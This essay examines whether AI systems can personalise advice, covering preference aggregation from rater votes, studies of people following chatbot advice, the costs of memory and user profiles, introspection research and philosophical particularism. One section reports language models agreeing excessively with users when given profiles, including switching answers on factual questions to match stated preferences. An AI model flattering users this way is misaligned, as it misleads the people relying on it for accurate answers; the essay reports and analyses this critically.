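Suppose 100 raters judge possible replies to someone who asks where to eat. Each reply names one restaurant. The raters don't know whether the person likes cheese, so they vote by their own tastes.

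| Restaurant | 60 raters who like cheese | 40 raters who hate it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cheese in everything) | 8 | 1 | 5.2 |
| B (no cheese) | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| C (no cheese, duller) | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

If the raters compare only A and B, A wins 60 votes to 40, so its fitted strength is 1.5 times B's. A model trained to give the highest-scoring reply will recommend A to everybody, even though B has a much better average. The votes record which restaurant each rater prefers but not by how much, so a mild preference among 60 people outweighs a strong one among 40.

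The result changes if the raters also compare A and B with C. A then gets 60 votes against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B gets 40 against A and 100 against C, for a total of 140. C gets 40 in total. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores rank the options by these totals, as a voting rule called the Borda count does. B now comes first, although nobody's tastes have changed.

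Either way, the model learns one reply for everyone. Whether the raters like cheese is hidden context, which affects their votes but doesn't appear in the data. If the question had included "I can't stand cheese", all the raters could have voted for B, and the model could have learned to answer that person differently. Pooling votes therefore does the most harm to people whose needs are unusual and unstated.

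This mechanism probably isn't the only reason twins give typical answers, since any predictor with little information about a person should do the same. There is some evidence that training plays a part. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that, in tests on a benchmark called Psych-201, the training developers do after a model has learned from text made several families of models behave less like people. But that stage includes much more than pooled votes.

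### Do people want different models?

How much pooling matters depends on how much people's tastes in AI answers differ. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models and choose the better one. They ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each user's ranking with the overall one.

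Gârbacea and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts two players' scores after every game. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average was only 0.04, and 57 per cent of users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

However, a few dozen votes are little evidence for ranking 20 models. Users made an average of 59 queries each, so if each query produced one vote between two models, a typical model appeared in only about six of a user's votes. Suppose all users had the same tastes, and a model one standard deviation better than average would win 65 per cent of its votes in the long run. Over six votes, a model's win rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the real differences between models. Personal rankings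 based on 59 votes would then correlate with the true ranking at only about 0.59, and rankings based on 25 votes at about 0.43. The Elo result is therefore close to what one might see if everyone agreed.

The Bradley–Terry result is even weaker evidence of different tastes. Both methods used the same votes from the same people, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from the calculations. If a model wins all three of its votes, no finite Bradley–Terry strength fits best, because a higher one always fits better. An average model will win three out of three one time in eight. Elo starts every model at the same score and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, which works somewhat like shrinkage. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but with so few votes it is also more sensitive to luck.

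The researchers do report some evidence that users' tastes really differ. A program that used the topics and writing style of a user's questions predicted personal Elo ratings with 35 per cent less error than the average ratings did. But they tested it on only 18 users and had chosen its design by how well it did on those same 18, so the improvement is probably overstated. A more direct test would split each user's votes at random into two halves and rank the models from each. If tastes really differ, the two rankings should resemble each other more than either resembles a ranking made from the same number of other people's votes.

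## What happens when people follow personalised advice

The tests of digital twins and recommenders compared predictions with people's choices, answers or ratings, so they don't show whether anyone ends up better off after acting on a recommendation. To find that out, researchers have to give some people advice, give others something else and compare how the groups are doing later.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 people from a broadly representative UK sample answered questions about their mood and well-being and chose a subject: health, careers or relationships. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight versions gave advice on the chosen subject, and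 differed in whether the model had extra safety instructions, aimed to give concrete suggestions, and could see the person's demographic details and answers. In the ninth, people chatted about their hobbies.

About 95 per cent of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice. Access to personal information raised the share from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, while the other two variations made no reliable difference. Over 60 per cent followed even the advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, so people did not become much more cautious when more was at stake.

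Following the advice brought no lasting benefit over chatting about hobbies. The researchers combined about ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Relative to their starting scores, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group immediately after the conversation. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

At the follow-up, personalised advice did better than unpersonalised advice by 0.05, which is very small given that scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1. It only matched the hobby chat. Greater willingness to follow the advice probably doesn't explain the gain over unpersonalised advice. People who followed advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. Even if the advice caused all of that difference, persuading another 4 people in 100 to follow it would raise the average by less than 0.005.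 The rest may have come from better advice, a more comfortable conversation or chance.

These results come from people's own reports after one conversation with one model, which had much less information about them than an assistant with months of chats would have.

### What an average effect near zero can hide

Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether the average hid harm to individuals. They used two short questionnaires, on depression and anxiety, with established thresholds for clinical concern. In every version of the conversation, including the hobby chat, about 6 to 8 per cent of people crossed a threshold or got worse by a meaningful amount.

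The advice therefore doesn't seem to have increased the total number of people who got worse, but it may still have harmed some of them. Suppose 7 people in 100 would get worse after a hobby chat and 7 in 100 after advice. The same 7 people might get worse either way, or the advice might protect those 7 and harm 7 others. Each participant had only one of the conversations, so we can't tell from the totals which happened.

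The trial could also have missed a modest change in the total. Only about 240 people in the hobby group completed the follow-up, so a rate of 7 per cent means about 17 people. With so few people, the true rates for advice and hobbies could differ by roughly 3 percentage points in either direction.

Comparing how widely people's results vary in the two groups can reveal some hidden gains and losses. Suppose well-being after a hobby chat has a standard deviation of 1, and advice raises it by 0.5 for half the people and lowers it by 0.5 for the rest, regardless of how they would otherwise have felt. The average doesn't change, but the standard deviation rises to about 1.12. This check can fail if advice mostly helps people who would have done badly and harms people who would have done well, because the spread may then stay the same or shrink.

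Without a comparison group, it is also easy to credit personalisation with changes that would have happened anyway. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. The model remembered earlier conversations with some people, had a summary of a questionnaire filled in by others, and had no personal information about the rest. Over the five days, people's views of the model's competence and usefulness changed, and so did how close they felt to it, mostly because they kept using it. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. A company that surveyed only the users of its personalised assistant could easily mistake the effects of repeated use for those of personalisation.

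### Advice that works and advice that people follow

The advice that most helps those who follow it may be advice that few people will follow. Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked whether an app should give that advice or less effective advice that more people will follow. They described four situations, which were driving to an airport, investing for retirement, training for a 5-kilometre run and adopting a healthier lifestyle. In the airport example, some participants read that a long detour gives drivers a 90 per cent chance of catching their flight, but only 15 per cent will take it. A route that looks more direct gives them a 15 per cent chance, and 90 per cent will take it. Other participants saw a milder version, with 60 and 45 per cent in place of 90 and 15.

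Of the 817 people whose answers the researchers kept, 80.5 per cent preferred the advice that worked better for those who followed it. This share was 90 per cent for the airport and about 74 per cent for running and for healthier living. It hardly changed whether people answered as the app's developer, as its user or as someone judging which advice was more ethical. Some said it was up to each user whether to follow good advice. Those who preferred the easier advice often argued that partial progress by many people was worth more than complete success for a few. Nobody gave this reason for the airport, where partial progress still means missing the flight.

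Despite the study's title, the easier advice doesn't help more people reach their goal. When drivers are advised to take the detour, 15 per cent follow the advice and have a 90 per cent chance of catching their flight, so 13.5 per cent of all drivers take the detour and catch it. When they are advised to take the direct-looking route, 90 per cent follow the advice and have a 15 per cent chance, which is also 13.5 per cent of all drivers. Dove and colleagues gave people who ignored the advice a 1 per cent chance, which barely changes the totals. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would still choose the more effective advice if it meant fewer successes overall. The results also exclude nearly half of the original 1,589 participants, mostly because they failed an attention test or misunderstood the probabilities.

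Personalisation could help a great deal here, because an app doesn't have to give everyone the same advice. Suppose everyone who would take the detour would also take the direct-looking route if the app offered nothing else. If the app could identify the 15 per cent of drivers who would take the detour, it could recommend the detour to them and the direct-looking route to everyone else. About 25 per cent of drivers would then catch their flights, compared with about 14 per cent when everyone gets the same advice. The app would need information about what each person is willing to do, which it could get by asking or by offering the direct-looking route to anyone who turns down the detour.

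### Becoming more personal without fitting better

Personal information improves a recommendation only if it leads to a better option. An assistant could tell Bloom that a restaurant is perfect for a busy psychologist, but if every dish there contains cheese, the recommendation would suit him no better than a generic one.

An assistant that remembers a lot has to work out which facts matter for each request. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user's vegetarianism always matters when they order food and their liking for Sichuan cuisine may matter, but that liking is irrelevant when they check the weather. Developers can make this judgement worse by asking for too much personalisation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a set of instructions, labelled "aggressive", that tells a model to tailor its examples and emphasis to the user even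 when the question is purely factual.

The remembered facts may also be wrong. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model infer lasting facts about people from real chats. The most common problem was generalising too far, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. The model also mistook a fictional cover letter for evidence that a user had five years of marketing experience.

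Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without a user profile and past chats. They measured whether responses avoided irrelevant personal references, what share of the options useful to the user the responses mentioned, and whether the responses avoided excessive agreement. The table shows how scores for four of the models changed when the researchers added both a profile and past chats. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

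| Model | Avoids irrelevant references | Mentions useful options | Avoids excessive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86.0 | 87.4 → 35.1 | 76.2 → 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 33.8 | 86.2 → 34.8 | 49.0 → 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 → 21.5 | 71.3 → 22.1 | 55.1 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 → 61.5 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 100 → 44.9 |

Some of these changes are less alarming than they look. A model with no personal information has nothing personal to mention, so it will almost always get full marks in the first column. Mentioning fewer options can also help, because someone who asks where to eat may want the best two restaurants, not all twenty that would do. The score measures how many useful options a model leaves out, not whether it keeps the best ones. But Wang and colleagues found that the omissions varied with users' age, gender and physical health, and that these omissions reinforced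 social stereotypes. If a model stops suggesting walking holidays to anyone over 70, for example, its advice is more closely tied to the user's profile but worse for a 75-year-old who loves hiking.

Agreement is harder to judge, because an assistant should often go along with what people want. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8 per cent of the responses they examined switched sides. Switching would be right for a restaurant recommendation if Bloom started to like cheese, but it is wrong for a factual question, whose answer doesn't depend on what the user prefers. Profiles also reduced accuracy by up to 4.3 per cent on test questions in maths, common sense and general knowledge.

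Most of the irrelevant references to personal information disappeared when a model was asked to consider first whether it needed that information. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them rose from 15.6 to 91.0. But its score for mentioning useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, compared with 83.0 when it had no personal information. So even if a model stops mentioning a user's profile, the profile can still narrow its suggestions. The researchers wrote the past chats to tempt models into these mistakes, so the scores don't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

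*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's message called for correction or doubt. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile just before the message increased this inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Past conversations also increased it, even when they came from a different fictional user, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. At least some of the extra agreement therefore did not depend on having information about the right person.

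A useful test would be to show people two answers to their own question, one based on their data and one based on a stranger's, without saying which is which. If they don't prefer their own, the personal details probably aren't helping. Zhang and colleagues found that people judged 54.6 per cent of personalised responses to be no better than generic ones, while AI judges gave the personalised responses inflated scores. Developers who rely on AI judges could therefore make an assistant more personal and wrongly believe they had made it more helpful.

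### When people think they are the exception

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human, partly because they worried that a machine would overlook what is different about them. The researchers call this worry "uniqueness neglect". The reluctance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

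This reluctance has limits. Pezzo and Beckstead pointed out in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020) that in three of the original experiments, people on average preferred the AI when they knew it performed better than the human. The original researchers replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020) that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They see the reluctance as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as accuracy and price.

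More recent evidence suggests that people's general aversion to AI is fairly small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, which varied by context and was changing quickly. According to MIT Sloan, another meta-analysis, covering more than 160 studies, found that people tend to prefer AI only when they think both that it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't need personalisation. In Luettgau's trial, three quarters of people followed an AI's advice on personal problems, so such doubts evidently don't stop most people from using AI advice.

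The worry can't justify most people in rejecting advice that works for most people. In the town with the hundred diners, only ten hate the popular restaurant. If fifty people avoided it because they felt different, at most ten of them would be right. Even if all ten cheese-haters were among the fifty, they would gain 60 points in total and the other forty would lose 80. People are also more willing to let an AI treat someone else than treat them, which points to the same mistake, since each of them is one of the people others would let it treat.

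Almost everyone is unusual in some way, but most unusual traits don't affect which option is best. Being left-handed gives a doctor no reason to change a patient's blood pressure prescription, but kidney disease might well. A patient with kidney disease has reason to worry if the system has no record of it, or if its developers tested the system on too few people with the condition.

Even then, a human doctor is a better choice only if the doctor will notice the relevant fact and use it well, and the comparisons of experts with formulas give some reason to doubt this. A doctor who checks the system's advice can help most with exceptions as clear as Professor X's broken leg. Calling care personalised may reassure patients without making it suit them better. A patient with kidney disease would learn more by asking whether the system took the disease into account and whether that changed the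 recommendation.

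## Values people cannot put into words

A patient with kidney disease can at least tell the system about the disease. But someone might look through a list of well-reviewed restaurants, feel that none of them is right and be unable to say why. They may be mistaken about what drives their choices, or they may know exactly what they like but be unable to describe it. Or perhaps no set of rules could capture what they value, however articulate they were. Any of these would make a questionnaire less useful, but a system that learns from people's choices can do so without their explanations.

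### Mistaken reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, though the pairs were in fact identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

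In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the mess in the baby's crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving people found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the effect. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted much the same thing. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions with general theories about what causes such reactions. When these theories are right, as they sometimes are, so are the explanations.

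The experiments can't show how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected mistakes. The shoppers may not even have been mistaken. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks suggest that they looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. With identical pairs, this rule leads to the one on the far right. The shoppers would then have been comparing quality, just as they said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order. (They can't all have followed the rule exactly, or they would all have chosen the last pair.)

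*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment asked about the causes of a decision process, while introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. Others view introspection less favourably. Sher and Winkielman (2014), for example, argue in a reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

The stocking experiment matters less for recommendations than its fame suggests, because the stockings' position on the table influenced shoppers' choices without being something they valued. A shopper can be unaware of that influence and still know that she wants stockings that are warm and don't ladder.

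### When explaining a preference changes it

Asking people for their reasons may also make their choices worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. After tasting them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others explained how they had chosen their university subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who analysed the jams had a correlation of only 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other students. A second study, of 243 students choosing courses, also found that analysing reasons moved choices away from expert opinion.

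Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then base their judgement on it, even if it had little to do with their first reaction.

The MIT Press Reader article raises two doubts about the jam experiment. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten some of what they tasted. In an early version, five students gave reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts. But five people are too few to prove anything. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to fit their reasons because they thought the researchers would check.

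A more basic problem for advice to one person is that agreeing with experts isn't the same as choosing well for oneself. Bloom isn't wrong to disagree with restaurant critics about cheese. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted this point and measured people's own satisfaction instead. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, mostly of cats. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each student then chose a poster to take home, with nobody watching.

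Ninety-five per cent of the students who hadn't given reasons took one of the paintings, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. The researchers telephoned the students about 25 days later to ask whether they had hung the poster up, whether they planned to keep it and how much they liked it. On a combined score with an average of about zero, the students who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others +0.26. The gap seemed to be larger among those who had taken few art courses, but the study was too small to establish this.

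Wilson and colleagues think that the students found it easier to say something nice about a cat than about a Monet, talked themselves into liking the cat, and then gradually returned to their usual taste. The figures only partly fit this explanation. Students who gave reasons but still took a painting should have been as happy as anyone else, yet they scored −0.10, compared with +0.23 for those who took a painting without giving reasons. This difference may be due to chance, because the comparison involves only 33 people, grouped by the poster they chose. If it isn't, explaining one's taste may make a picture less enjoyable even when it doesn't change the choice.

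Another well-known claim about thinking too much has done badly in later tests. Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported that 60 per cent of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after being distracted by puzzles, compared with 25 per cent after thinking carefully. A different Dutch team tested almost 400 people under a range of conditions, and about 60 per cent chose the best option whether or not they had been distracted. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on small experiments about deliberation, though it doesn't refute the jam and poster studies, which tested the effect of giving reasons.

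Wilson and colleagues said they were not criticising all self-reflection. People can probably explain accurately why they like a can opener, and focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't seem to distort it. To learn someone's taste in pictures, an assistant might therefore do better to ask which ones they like before asking why.

### How well people know their own priorities

Almost thirty years after Nisbett and Wilson's paper, Johansson et al. (2006) remarked in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that everybody cited the earlier paper but no systematic research programme had built on it. A much larger test has since given more encouraging results. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. A table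 described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Afterwards, people reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

The weights people said they gave to attributes had an average correlation with the weights fitted to their choices of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded.

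Morris and colleagues also checked whether people were just inferring their priorities from what they had chosen. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' average correlations were lower than people's own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This result counts against Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people explain their own behaviour no better than observers could.

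The experiment was an easy test in one respect, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, because the table had already put everything that could matter into words. Someone who dislikes a flat because it feels gloomy would have found no row for gloominess, and the experiment can't show whether they would have thought of the word themselves.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people use successfully but can't describe. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he began from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was recognising a face. We can pick out a friend among a thousand strangers, but we usually can't say how.

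Polanyi thought that we recognise a face by relying on the eyes, nose and mouth without concentrating on them, because our attention is on the whole face. If we focus on the parts, we may lose sight of the whole, as a pianist may stumble when she starts thinking about her fingers. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which describing a remembered face made people worse at recognising it. Many laboratories later repeated the experiment together and found the same effect, but smaller.

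Tacit knowledge differs from the mistakes that Nisbett and Wilson described, because the person need not be wrong about anything. Suppose a diner can tell by looking through a restaurant's window whether she will enjoy an evening there. She says she looks for somewhere "cosy", so a guide sends her to a place with candles and low ceilings, and she sees at once that she won't enjoy it. Her judgement is reliable, but the value behind it isn't articulable, because nobody else can use her description to choose a restaurant for her.

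A diner who can't say what makes a restaurant cosy could still communicate it by picking out cosy ones from photographs. Polanyi discussed a similar police method, in which a witness builds a likeness of a suspect by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. He accepted that this conveys much of what the witness knows, although the witness still can't say how they match a remembered nose to a picture.

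Newell and Shanks describe a similar result with general practitioners, who decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. From these decisions, researchers calculated how much weight each doctor gave to facts such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, each doctor saw twelve bar charts of such weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed most like their own. Their chart was among the three 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The doctors could therefore recognise something about their own judgement, though far from perfectly.

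### Whether rules can capture a value

The diner might eventually find better words, or a good interviewer might find them for her. The philosopher John McDowell made a stronger claim in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), where he argued that nobody could reduce a virtue such as kindness to a set of rules.

His argument starts from the idea that a kind person reliably sees what kindness requires in a particular situation, and that this is a sort of knowledge. To codify it, someone would have to write down general principles that, given the facts, identified the kind thing to do in every case. But whatever principles a thoughtful adult writes down, applying them mechanically will sooner or later give an answer that the same adult can see is wrong. This can happen without the adult changing their mind, because no formula could have captured their view of kindness in the first place. A kind person's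 knowledge must therefore consist in noticing which facts matter in each case, not in applying principles.

McDowell argues that a person's judgements can be consistent without a rule, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing that he is doing the same as before. Repeating the rule won't help, because he will interpret the words in his own way. So even in arithmetic, continuing correctly depends on sharing other people's sense of the natural next step. If that is enough for consistency in arithmetic, it can be enough for judgements about kindness too.

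This answers the objection, but it doesn't prove the crucial step that every set of principles will fail in some case. McDowell relies mainly on readers' experience of moral life to support that step. The arithmetic example also doesn't show that machines can't go on as people do, since calculators add 2 correctly.

### Reasons that change sides

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) and earlier work, Jonathan Dancy gave a more detailed account of why principles might fail. The central argument for his view, called particularism, is roughly as follows.

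1. The same fact can support a belief in one case and count against it in another. An object that looks red is normally likely to be red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue.
2. Reasons for action work in the same way as reasons for belief.
3. So a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another.
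4. A moral principle says that some fact always counts in the same direction.
5. So good judgement can't depend on having a supply of such principles.

Dancy calls the third step holism about reasons. The two friends who wanted to reconnect provide an example. A lively room counts against a restaurant when they need to talk, but in favour of it when they are celebrating a birthday. Suppose they would rate their evenings like this:

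| | Quiet restaurant | Lively restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up after a long time | 8 | 4 |
| Birthday party | 4 | 8 |

A guide that gave liveliness one fixed weight would be useless here. Quiet and lively restaurants both average 6, so the best fixed weight is zero. The guide would always predict 6 and be wrong by 2 points each time.

### More complicated principles

Generalists, who think that good judgement rests on principles, can accept the ratings in the table. The principle might be that liveliness is good unless the friends need to talk, which fits all four. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a fact counts as a reason. Step 4 in Dancy's argument therefore describes only the simplest kind of principle.

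A particularist will expect these exceptions to have exceptions of their own. If the friends need to discuss something private, a noisy room may be better after all, because nobody at the next table can overhear. A generalist can add this condition as well, or look for a deeper principle that covers every case, such as choosing a place where the friends can do what they came to do. That principle may never fail, but a stranger couldn't apply it without already understanding what the friends came to do and what would get in their way.

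A principle broad enough to avoid exceptions may therefore take good judgement to apply. For someone designing a questionnaire, this matters more than whether exceptionless principles exist, because a value is articulable only if somebody else can apply it to a new case. They may not be able to do that with a very broad principle.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made another generalist argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn moral words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They could hardly do this unless right acts shared a pattern that a learner could pick up. A principle could in theory describe that pattern, though it might be far too long for anyone to use. Particularists can reply that learning to see resemblances doesn't require a formula behind them. But this reply accepts that people learn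 from examples, as a recommender would also have to.

### Unstatable but learnable

Phones can recognise their owners' faces, although no engineer wrote down the rule people use to recognise a face. A typical face-recognition system turns each photograph into a list of a hundred or more numbers. Engineers train it on many photographs of known people, without having to describe any face, and adjust it until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce different ones. The system can then recognise someone in a new photograph by finding the closest stored list.

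The same approach works for some human judgements. In two papers reviewed by Newell and Shanks, Reilly and Doherty compared the weights people said they used with weights fitted to their past judgements. The fitted weights predicted people's further judgements better in almost every case. This may be partly because a person states their weights once, while the fitted weights draw on every judgement they made. Better questions can reverse the result. Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews with 19 flight instructors, and for 12 of them, the instructor's own account predicted their judgements better than fitted weights did.

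People can be wrong about their own reasons, and they can know things they can't put into words. These are good arguments against relying on questionnaires, but they don't show that prediction must fail. Premise 4 of the opening argument is that people can't state some of what matters to them and that nobody can read it from their behaviour. The evidence on introspection and tacit knowledge supports only the first of these claims.

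Predicting what someone will choose isn't the same as finding what is good for them. A program trained on the stocking shoppers' choices could correctly predict that people will take the pair on the right, but moving a pair to the right wouldn't make it better. A shop that recorded only which posters people took home would count every cat poster taken as a success, and it would need data from three weeks later to learn whether people still liked what they chose.

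Whether uncodifiable values are harder to learn depends on what "uncodifiable" means. A trained network is a finite set of rules, made up of a program and a long list of numbers, but nobody could read those numbers as advice. So if McDowell means that nobody could state principles for a stranger to apply, a network might still learn to make the same judgements. If he means that a person's judgements follow no finite pattern at all, no machine could reproduce all of them. But then it would be hard to see how other people could learn them either, and McDowell thinks people learn to be kind through their upbringing.

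Holism makes learning slower. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe a restaurant. If each feature always counts the same way, a system has to learn ten weights and a starting score for each diner. If any two features can affect each other, it has to learn 45 more weights. If every combination can matter in its own way, there are 1,024 kinds of restaurant, and few people will ever rate that many. A diner's ratings of one kind are also no sure guide to their ratings of another.

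Other people's data can fill much of this gap. Most people probably prefer a quiet room when they need to talk, so a system can learn that pattern from them and apply it to someone with a short record. This doesn't work for a person whose reasons combine in a way that few others share. Someone might like lively rooms and window tables as much as anyone else but hate the two together, and averaging other diners' preferences wouldn't reveal that. Mainstream bias therefore affects people with unusual reasons as well as people with unusual tastes.

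### Old examples and new cases

A model fitted to past cases can still be wrong about the next one, especially if the next one is unlike them. Suppose a developer hides 200 of a diner's past choices from the model, and it predicts 180 of them correctly. If her next choices are of the same kind, the model will probably be right about 86 to 94 per cent of the time. That range does not show which choices the model will get wrong, and it may not hold if she moves abroad or has a baby.

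Several patterns can fit the same past cases but give different predictions for a new one, just as the pupil's correct answers when adding 2 as far as 1,000 fitted more than one rule. If every quiet restaurant the diner liked was also close to her home, a model could have learned that she likes short journeys and be right every time until she goes on holiday. Similarly, the past choices of the two people who avoid cheese for different reasons don't show which of them would eat at a new vegan-cheese restaurant.

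But a friend offers no guarantee either, because the friend has also seen only a limited number of cases and may have drawn the wrong lesson from them. The model's lack of a guarantee is therefore no reason to trust the friend more, although one of them may still be more reliable.

A friend has some advantages in new situations. The friend can ask a question, may know the diner's reasons, and shares much of her sense of which cases are alike. McDowell thought people rely on this shared sense when rules don't settle a case. A friend would probably not assume she chose quiet restaurants because they were a short walk away. A model trained on a large amount of human writing may learn some of this shared sense, and an assistant can ask questions too. But a friend's mistake affects one person, while an assistant may make the same mistake for thousands of people whose records look alike.

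The evidence reported so far doesn't settle whether friends or models make better predictions about a person. The recommender that Yeomans and colleagues tested did better than friends and family at recommending jokes, but jokes are a familiar kind of item with plenty of ratings. Peng's digital twins were tested mostly on new questions and did poorly at telling people apart. A fair comparison would put the same new questions to a close friend of each participant. Even then, a prediction could be right or wrong only if the person already had an answer, and someone deciding whether to change career or have a child may not have one yet.

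## Values that are not settled before the choice

If someone hasn't yet formed a preference, a recommender can't find it, however good its data are. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic quotes a story about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic argues that many preferences are like the third umpire's calls, because people work out what they prefer when asked, and how they are asked affects the answer.

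### Preferences that change with the question

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had students choose between paired bets and later put a price on each bet. Each pair combined a safe bet with a long shot of about the same average value. The pair below comes from their interview with one student, who did both tasks three times.

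| | Chances | Average result | Lowest price he would sell for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 11 in 36 to win 1,600 points, 25 in 36 to lose 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 to win 400 points, 1 in 36 to lose 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

The student chose the safe bet every time but always priced the long shot higher. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his choices and prices. But a trader could exploit this. If the student values the long shot at 550 points, he should be willing to buy it for 550. He would then swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sell the safe bet for 400. He would have lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the trader could repeat the process.

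Most students were inconsistent in the same way. Of 173 who answered questions about imaginary bets, 73 per cent priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. In another experiment, 14 students received careful individual instructions and played for real winnings. When they had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time. The opposite inconsistency occurred only 11 per cent of the time, so carelessness can't explain the pattern.

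Lichtenstein and Slovic later ran a version of the experiment at a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, gamblers chose each about equally often, but 88 per cent of them put a higher price on the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent still priced the long shot higher. Knowing which bet a gambler had chosen therefore barely helped predict which one they would price higher.

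In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit these results. They tested explanations such as weak incentives and people behaving oddly when psychologists run the experiment, but the reversals persisted. Slovic attributes them mainly to people putting too high a price on the long shot. When people name a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and reduce it too little, while the chances matter more when they choose. Reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two instead of money, which supports this explanation.

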